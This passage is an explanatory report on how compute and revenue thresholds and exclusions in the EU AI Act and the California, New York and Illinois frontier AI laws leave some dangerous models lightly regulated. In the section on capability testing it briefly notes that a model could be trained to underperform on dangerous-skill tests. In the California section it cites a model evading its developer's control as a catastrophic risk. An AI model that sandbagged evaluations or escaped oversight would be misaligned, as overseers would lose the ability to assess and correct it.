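# How Tiered Thresholds and Overlapping Laws Leave High-Risk AI Systems Lightly Regulated

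## How a law decides which systems to regulate

Tiered regulation imposes heavy duties on a small group of products or firms and light duties or none on the rest. Governments have long regulated banks, chemical plants and radioactive materials this way, and now do the same with artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI models and systems into tiers, as do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with the most advanced models. Depending on the law, a system's tier is based on how much computation its developer used to train it, how much revenue the developer earns, what people use the system for, or what harm it could do.

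A threshold separates two tiers and is a measurable quantity above which a legal duty begins. Most of these laws also contain exclusions, which exempt a system regardless of its risk, often because another law already applies to it. Together, thresholds and exclusions determine which developers must assess risks and report accidents. When they sort systems badly, they leave a coverage gap, meaning a system with much weaker legal duties than other systems of similar risk.

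### Why legislators draw lines at all

No regulator has the staff to examine every system and fit the duties to each one. CFATS, the US anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants, required reports only from sites that held a listed chemical above a set quantity. According to *Chemical Security* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), about 48,000 sites had to report, and officials classed around 3,400 of them as high-risk. Without that threshold, officials would have had to read far more reports without finding any more dangerous sites.

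Another reason to use a compute threshold is that setting it at a very expensive level of computation exempts small developers. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes time and money, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that in-depth tests and audits may be too much for small organisations, academics and individuals. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4, released in 2023, cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and a company that can spend that much can also pay for a compliance department.

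Firms also want to know beforehand whether a law covers them. Developers budget their computation before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a computation threshold. They can't do this with a threshold based on abilities, because nobody can reliably establish a model's abilities until it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) similarly support using a number because many companies have to work out whether the AI Act applies to them, and the conditions should be simple to check.

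### Risk, proxy and threshold

Give every system two numbers. R is its true risk, the harm it could do weighted by how likely that harm is. X is a proxy, something easy to measure that the law uses in place of R. The legislature picks a threshold T, and the rule is then:

**strict duties apply if X > T and no exclusion applies.**

The rule does not include R, so the law works only to the extent that systems with a high R also have a high X. It makes an error when a dangerous system has a low X and escapes the strict duties (a false negative), or when a safe system has a high X and has to meet them (a false positive).

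In this invented example, a country has ten AI systems, each with a risk score (R) and a proxy score from 0 to 100. A system counts as dangerous if its R is 60 or more.

| System | True risk R | Proxy X | Does an exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 90 | 95 | no |
| Coding agent | 80 | 70 | no |
| Power-grid controller | 75 | 85 | yes |
| Small biology model | 70 | 30 | no |
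| Software-vulnerability finder | 65 | 45 | no |
| Video generator | 40 | 75 | no |
| Translation model | 35 | 55 | no |
| Weather model | 25 | 60 | no |
| Speech transcriber | 15 | 35 | no |
| Chess program | 10 | 10 | no |

With T at 50, strict duties fall on five systems. Two of them, the general assistant and the coding agent, belong there. The video generator, the translation model and the weather model don't. Meanwhile the law misses the biology model and the vulnerability finder, whose X is too low, and the grid controller, which has an exclusion. Moving T changes the counts like this:

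| Threshold T | False negatives (dangerous, no strict duties) | False positives (safe, strict duties) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 covers the vulnerability finder without burdening any safe system, so 50 was a bad choice. A legislature would never have chosen it if it could see the column for R, but no legislature can. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 covers the biology model but also burdens the speech transcriber, which is a good trade if missing a dangerous system is worse than burdening a safe one. Lowering it from 80 to 40 covers two dangerous systems and burdens three safe ones, so it is a good trade only if missing a dangerous system is more than 1.5 times as bad as burdening a safe one. Lowering it from 20 to 0 only burdens the chess program.

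(Half the systems in this example are dangerous, which flatters the law. In the chemical programme about 7 percent of the reporting sites turned out to be high-risk. In a population like that, a lower threshold will usually bring in many more safe systems for each dangerous one it catches.)

The grid controller is exempt from the strict duties at every value of T because the law excludes it, whatever its X, and leaves it to a weaker energy law. Some exclusions are harmless because the other law imposes equally heavy duties, but this energy law does not. Moving the threshold helps only when the problem is a poor proxy, and even then it has drawbacks. Suppose the legislature also limits the strict duties to firms above a certain revenue, and the coding agent comes from a start-up with hardly any sales. The agent would then be exempt too, whatever T is, even though its R is 80.

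The rule also depends on somebody, usually the developer, measuring X and reporting it. If the maker of the general assistant doesn't tell the regulator that the model exists, or that it has caused an accident, the duties exist in law but nobody enforces them. A rule can also lapse or start years late. While it is not in force, none of the ten systems has strict duties, not even the ones the legislature sorted correctly.

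More than one of these failures can affect the same system. If the biology model also comes from a tiny start-up, lowering T to 20 is no longer enough to bring it under the law, and neither is abolishing the size test while T stays at 50. Because neither change works alone, it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that the threshold or the size test wasn't part of the problem.

### Training compute, the usual proxy

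For general-purpose AI models, legislators have mostly settled on training compute as the measure. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips carry out to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo and colleagues liken this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

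One can estimate it on the back of an envelope. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text cut into word fragments called tokens, compares its predictions with the text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. So

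**C ≈ 6 × P × D,**

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines work through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Another model in the same annex has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It has less than a sixth of the larger model's parameters but took more compute because it was trained on eleven times as much text. Only the smaller model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission will ordinarily treat a language model as "general-purpose".

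The formula suits standard dense large language models, in which every parameter helps process every token. For other models, a developer can calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second running at half that speed, used about 10²³ FLOP. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator or other outsider could in principle check a developer's claim against the invoices, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

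The number is less precise than it looks, though. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. A developer whose honest estimate is 95 percent of a threshold may have exceeded it by more than 20 percent.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Models generally improve as developers put more data, parameters and computation into them, but compute is a weaker guide to what any single model can do. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the general-purpose threshold, that can only transcribe speech. The Commission would not count this model as general-purpose, and it could count a model below the threshold that turns out to be broadly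 capable.

Testing a model's abilities directly would remove one of the two steps, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that abilities correspond more closely to risk. Their objections to relying on tests alone are mostly practical. Results shift with small changes in the wording of a question. Evaluators have no standard set of tests, so two of them can examine the same model and disagree about which side of a line it falls on. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous skills. It is also much easier to show that an ability is present than that it is absent, which is a problem when a test is used to exempt a model from regulation.

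Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore recommend compute as an initial filter: it picks out models that deserve a closer look, and the closer look determines what the developer must do. Koessler and colleagues add that no one should use a compute threshold to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view of compute as a trigger for scrutiny. (This agreement counts for less than three papers might suggest, since Heim co-wrote two of them and Koessler two.)

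This position is sensible, but it deals only with false positives. When the regulator takes a closer look at the weather model and finds nothing alarming, it can clear the model. A false negative never gets that closer look because the filter misses it, so the law needs another way to bring such a model in. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission place a particular model in the upper tier even though it falls below the line.

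A fixed threshold T covers more models over time, because computation gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. Sexton cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which found that at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the line for the AI Act's upper tier, by June 2025 and projected 357 by 2030. In the example of the ten systems, this has the same effect as moving down the table of thresholds, where the law misses fewer dangerous systems but burdens more systems needlessly. The change favours safety, provided that compute continues to track risk as well as it did when the legislature chose the number. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, dangerous models will fall below the threshold even while the total above it grows.

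### When several laws apply

The discussion so far has assumed a single law, but real systems are subject to several. GAO's 2015 guide, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, defines terms for the problems that result, and GAO applied those terms to chemical security in 2021.

- **Overlap**: several programmes have similar goals, pursue them through similar activities, or serve similar groups.
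- **Duplication**: two or more agencies or programmes do the same work for the same parties.
- **Fragmentation**: more than one agency, or more than one body within an agency, works in the same broad area, and there is room to serve the public better.

GAO devised these three terms largely to find waste, so they describe relations between programmes. None of them refers to a site or system that falls outside every programme, so "coverage gap" needs its own definition.

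Laws can overlap on some systems and miss others entirely. Suppose that, in the example of ten systems with T at 50, a second law covers the three systems power companies use: the general assistant, the weather model and the grid controller. The general assistant and the weather model now fall under both laws, so their makers file two sets of papers. The grid controller falls under only the infrastructure law. The biology model and the vulnerability finder, both dangerous, fall under neither. Each legislature wrote its law to address its own concern, so the overlap between the laws doesn't show what both leave out. GAO found both overlap and gaps in chemical security, where at least 550 of about 3,300 high-risk sites were also subject to other federal programmes, while more than 1,600 water and wastewater plants with reportable quantities of dangerous chemicals were not covered by the stricter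 programme.

Legislators hear mainly about duplication, because companies that have to file the same information twice complain, with reason, while a gap in the law creates no paperwork to complain about. An easy way to remove duplication is to add an exclusion. For example, legislators could exempt the general assistant from the AI law because the infrastructure law already covers it, and its developer would have one less set of papers to file. But if the infrastructure law is the weaker of the two, the exemption would leave the most dangerous system in the country more lightly regulated. An exclusion can also hide the size of the gap it creates. The plants outside the chemical programme did not have to go through the screening that would have established their risk, and when GAO reported in 2021, the two departments responsible had not assessed how far security fell short at those plants.

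## The tiers in current AI laws

Four laws now sort the most capable AI models this way. The EU AI Act's rules on models have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute as a proxy. However, the three state laws start at ten times the compute of the EU's upper tier and reserve their heaviest duties for firms with high revenue.

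### The EU's two tiers for models

The AI Act's lower tier consists of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its guidelines of 18 July 2025, the European Commission sets the usual threshold at 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language, as text or audio, or make images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes this as the usual amount of compute for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

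The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
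- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must not charge for the model and must publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it.

The lower tier's duties mostly involve documentation. A provider in this tier doesn't have to test whether its model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. That duty begins at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the EU AI Act presumes that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced ones and places it in the upper tier, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

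The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the upper-tier duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties count from the day the model passed the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

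Upper-tier providers must meet all the lower-tier obligations, without the open-source exemption. They must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU; track serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that choose another method must explain why it is adequate.

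Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all of this with fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that a company uses only internally also counts as on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under these rules. That is twice the amount that would put a new model in the upper tier, and the rule applies regardless of the purpose of the extra training.

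Often the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. If it can't estimate the amount either, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. In the example above, the threshold would drop from 2 × 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these two fallback figures as the ordinary thresholds. Anyone who relies on that summary will think the rule covers more modifiers of large models than it does.

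A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But according to the Future of Life Institute, a modifier of a model with systemic risk takes on all the upper-tier duties, including notification.

### California's two tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York and Illinois later copied most of its definitions.

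California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, a general range of outputs, and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains the model by rewarding good results. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the two stages total 1.1 × 10²⁶.

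California has no one-third rule for modifiers. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" on the model. The natural reading is that this excludes a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The definition also covers a company that has begun a large enough training run, even before the model exists.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk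 of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

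A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it will do about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from internal use. California lets the company decide what the framework says on these topics, so a weak framework that covers them all would satisfy much of the law, but the state can penalise the company for not following the framework it has published.

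Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They must also give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and report to directors quarterly.

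The penalty in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. It is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The whistleblower provisions, by contrast, cover all frontier developers and allow courts to award legal costs to an employee who wins.

SB 53 was stricter in earlier drafts. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late amendments that gave developers below $500 million the lighter transparency report and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

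### How New York changed its tests

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the original version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which had no revenue test. A frontier model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Developers would calculate that cost from average US cloud prices at the start of the final training run. A developer was "large" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

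The bill also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one to acquire similar abilities. Under the original bill, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training took.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the bill with California's text and adopted California's definition of the models covered. The amendments also removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and added the $500 million revenue test.

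Dropping the cost floor widened the law, because as computing gets cheaper, more training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside it. But the amendments also narrowed the law by dropping distilled models and adding a revenue test, which exempts firms that spend heavily on training but have few sales. They removed a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

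In some respects the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is still stricter than California's. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement with their owners and contact details, and they must renew it at least every two years. They also share the cost of the new office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. As in California, the larger penalties apply only to large developers. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research, and so is Empire AI, a research consortium.

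### What Illinois added

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. It uses the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds. Its main addition is an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party, which neither of those laws requires.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out how the audit works. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, can have no financial interest in the developer, and sees unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to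 follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could find full compliance even if the framework is too weak, because the audit checks the company against a framework the company wrote.

Under the Senate's version, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and renew it every year, but they don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. Audits begin on that later date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever comes last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates for audits under the signed Act. Transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports have no separate start date in the Senate's version, so they begin when the Act takes effect in 2027. During that year, a large developer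 must therefore summarise assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require it to have one.

Illinois requires an anonymous whistleblower channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine also says this goes further than California, but California's SB 53 already requires all three. Illinois does go further than New York, whose RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

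### The four laws side by side

The Illinois column follows the Senate's version.

| | EU AI Act (models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower tier begins** | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| **Upper tier begins** | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
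| **Lower-tier duties** | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary, EU representative | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements, whistleblower protection | Same as California, without whistleblower protection | Same as California |
| **Added in upper tier** | Notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Framework, risk summaries, internal-use reports, anonymous staff channel | Framework, risk summaries, internal-use reports, disclosure statement, share of costs | Everything in California's upper tier, plus disclosure statement, share of costs, annual audit |
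| **Incident deadline** | Without undue delay (upper tier only) | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| **Penalties** | Fines | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for not filing | Same as New York |
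| **Start** | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

### Three models under the four laws

Suppose that three companies each offer one language model in the EU and in all three states, and that every start date in the table has passed. None of the models is open-source, and the Commission has not designated any of them.

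**Model A took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and comes from a firm with billions in revenue.** That is four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the firm must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it, on top of the documentation and copyright duties. In California, New York and Illinois, the firm has no duties for this model, because the model is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and the firm's revenue matters only for models above it.

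That would remain largely true if the firm also had a frontier model. Its framework, risk summaries and incident reports would have to cover the frontier model but could leave out Model A. California makes one exception, in its whistleblower chapter, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size. Safety staff at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from Model A and keep their legal protection.

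**Model B took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and comes from a firm with $100 million in revenue.** The EU's compute threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so the firm has the same upper-tier duties as the maker of Model A. The three states treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two) and avoid misleading statements. California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. No state requires it to write a framework, publish a risk assessment or file a disclosure statement, and Illinois doesn't require an audit. The penalty clauses in all three laws don't cover the firm if it fails to report an incident, though a state might be able to use another law. The result would change if a larger company controlled the firm, because the revenue test includes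 affiliates' revenue.

New York's original bill would have regulated Model B much more strictly. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the price at which the bill's two tests coincide. Training Model B would then have cost about $200 million, enough to make its maker a large developer with the full set of duties. A firm with $100 million in revenue can spend that much if investors supply the money.

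**Model C took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and comes from a firm with billions in revenue.** Its training compute is fifty times the EU threshold for general-purpose models and half the threshold for systemic risk. The firm must prepare the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The EU's model rules don't require it to test for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The firm has no duties in the three states.

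The original New York bill could have made a difference here too. Its $5 million threshold would have applied to Model C if the firm had distilled it from a frontier model of its own. At the price assumed for Model B, training Model C would have cost almost exactly $5 million. Model A, at about $40 million, would have been well over the threshold if the firm had distilled it the same way. Under the amended law, neither is a frontier model, even if distilled from one.

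### How many models are over each line

Epoch AI counted at least 30 models over the 10²⁵ threshold in June 2025 and projects 357 in 2030. That would require growth of about 64 percent a year, which would put roughly 80 models over the threshold in mid-2027, 130 in mid-2028 and 220 in mid-2029. These intermediate figures are interpolated at a constant growth rate, and Epoch's own yearly projections may differ.

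Fewer models exceed 10²⁶ than 10²⁵, since every model above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. Epoch's 2030 projection of 357 models above 10²⁵ is therefore an upper limit on the number it implies will exceed the state laws' 10²⁶ threshold, but not a useful estimate of that number.

Counts of models above a compute threshold can differ without any of them being wrong. They may cover all models to date or only those released that year, and they may count each updated version separately or the whole family once. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it, so a model near the threshold may be counted as above or below it. The number of models with duties in the EU can also differ from the number above the threshold. It excludes models that nobody offers there and those whose providers persuade the Commission that they pose no systemic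 risk, and it includes any models below the threshold that the Commission designates.

The thresholds may also change. The European Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this.

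New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will name companies rather than individual models, and some companies have several frontier models. The maker of Model B won't be listed.

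## Why training compute misses some dangerous models

Model C took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and none of the four laws requires its developer to test it for dangerous abilities unless the European Commission designates it. That is reasonable if models trained with so little compute can't do much harm. How well the laws work therefore depends on how closely training compute matches the danger a model poses.

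Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk indirectly, through a model's loss and its abilities. More compute lowers loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. This relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Lower loss usually means greater abilities, although some abilities appear suddenly and a few get worse before they get better. Greater abilities usually mean greater risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with accidents and attacks.

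When several imperfect correlations link compute to risk, the overall correlation can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation has a strength of 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and ability, and 0.7 between ability and risk, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If the relationships are linear and each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

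A training compute threshold can wrongly include models that pose little danger or miss models that are dangerous. But better training methods, copying from larger models, extra computation during use and specialisation all tend to produce capable models with low training compute, which the threshold misses.

### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding model designs and training procedures that get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the range from earlier studies.

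If an ability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

**C = C₀ / gᵗ.**

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in the state laws. The middle row is an illustration, not one of Barnett's estimates.

| Yearly reduction (g) | After one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
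| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, a model that would have needed enough compute to reach the states' threshold needs only enough to reach the threshold for the EU's upper tier. With any further fall, a developer could build a model with the same ability using less compute than either threshold.

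The cost of training falls faster than the compute required, because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. They also cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. After two years, training a model with that ability would cost about $4 million at the lowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress and about $10,000 at the highest. The $10,000 figure is so low that the highest estimate probably doesn't hold for every ability or for several years in a row.

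The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have to choose a measure of performance to hold constant, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed choice. This also makes it hard to adjust a threshold for gains in efficiency, the way governments adjust pensions for inflation. Suppose a law had set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations "at 2023 efficiency". Three years later, a model would reach that threshold with 3.7 × 10²³ operations at the lowest estimated rate of progress and with 4.6 × 10¹⁹ at the highest. The first figure is 8,000 times the second, so developers and regulators could disagree widely about which models the law covered.

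A threshold doesn't have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit, since society may adapt in the meantime. If software companies have already used a large model to find and fix flaws in their products, a small model that reaches the same ability a year later will find fewer flaws left to exploit.

Small models are becoming more capable, and the number of models above the thresholds is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Lowering the thresholds to cover capable small models would put even more models above them.

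### Smaller models made from larger ones

To distil a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student), a developer has the teacher generate answers to many questions, often with its reasoning, and trains the student on them. The student needs less compute because it doesn't have to learn the same things from the much larger and messier data the teacher was trained on.

Take an invented teacher with a trillion parameters that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It writes a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student on it takes

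6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, counts the generation of synthetic data toward a model's training compute, so the student's total is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold for the upper tier. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is about a hundred times as much. New York's original clause on distilled models would also have missed this student, because generating the data and training the student cost about $1.4 million together at Heim and Koessler's price per operation, below the clause's $5 million minimum.

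Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, collected evidence that small models are catching up with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She also found that many large models did worse than the best small one. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

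These comparisons count parameters, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. They are still relevant to the EU's upper tier, because a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example of a small model trained on a lot of text. Leaked test questions in the training data can also inflate leaderboard scores, and a high score on general questions doesn't show that a model can do anything dangerous.

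Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute than distillation. Heim and Koessler report that developers usually spend about 1 percent of the original training compute on it. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore almost never reach the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers, however much it changed what the model can do.

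### More computation at the time of use

Training compute is fixed once the developer finishes the model, but users can still make the model more capable by using more computation each time they run it. They can let it reason longer before it answers, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result, or connect it to software tools and let it work in a loop.

Repeated attempts show how cheap this can be. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 5 percent of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

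**1 − 0.95ⁿ.**

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 51 percent with 14 attempts and about 99 percent with 90. If the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, 90 attempts take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten million times as much. The user has made an unreliable model reliable for this problem without changing its legal tier.

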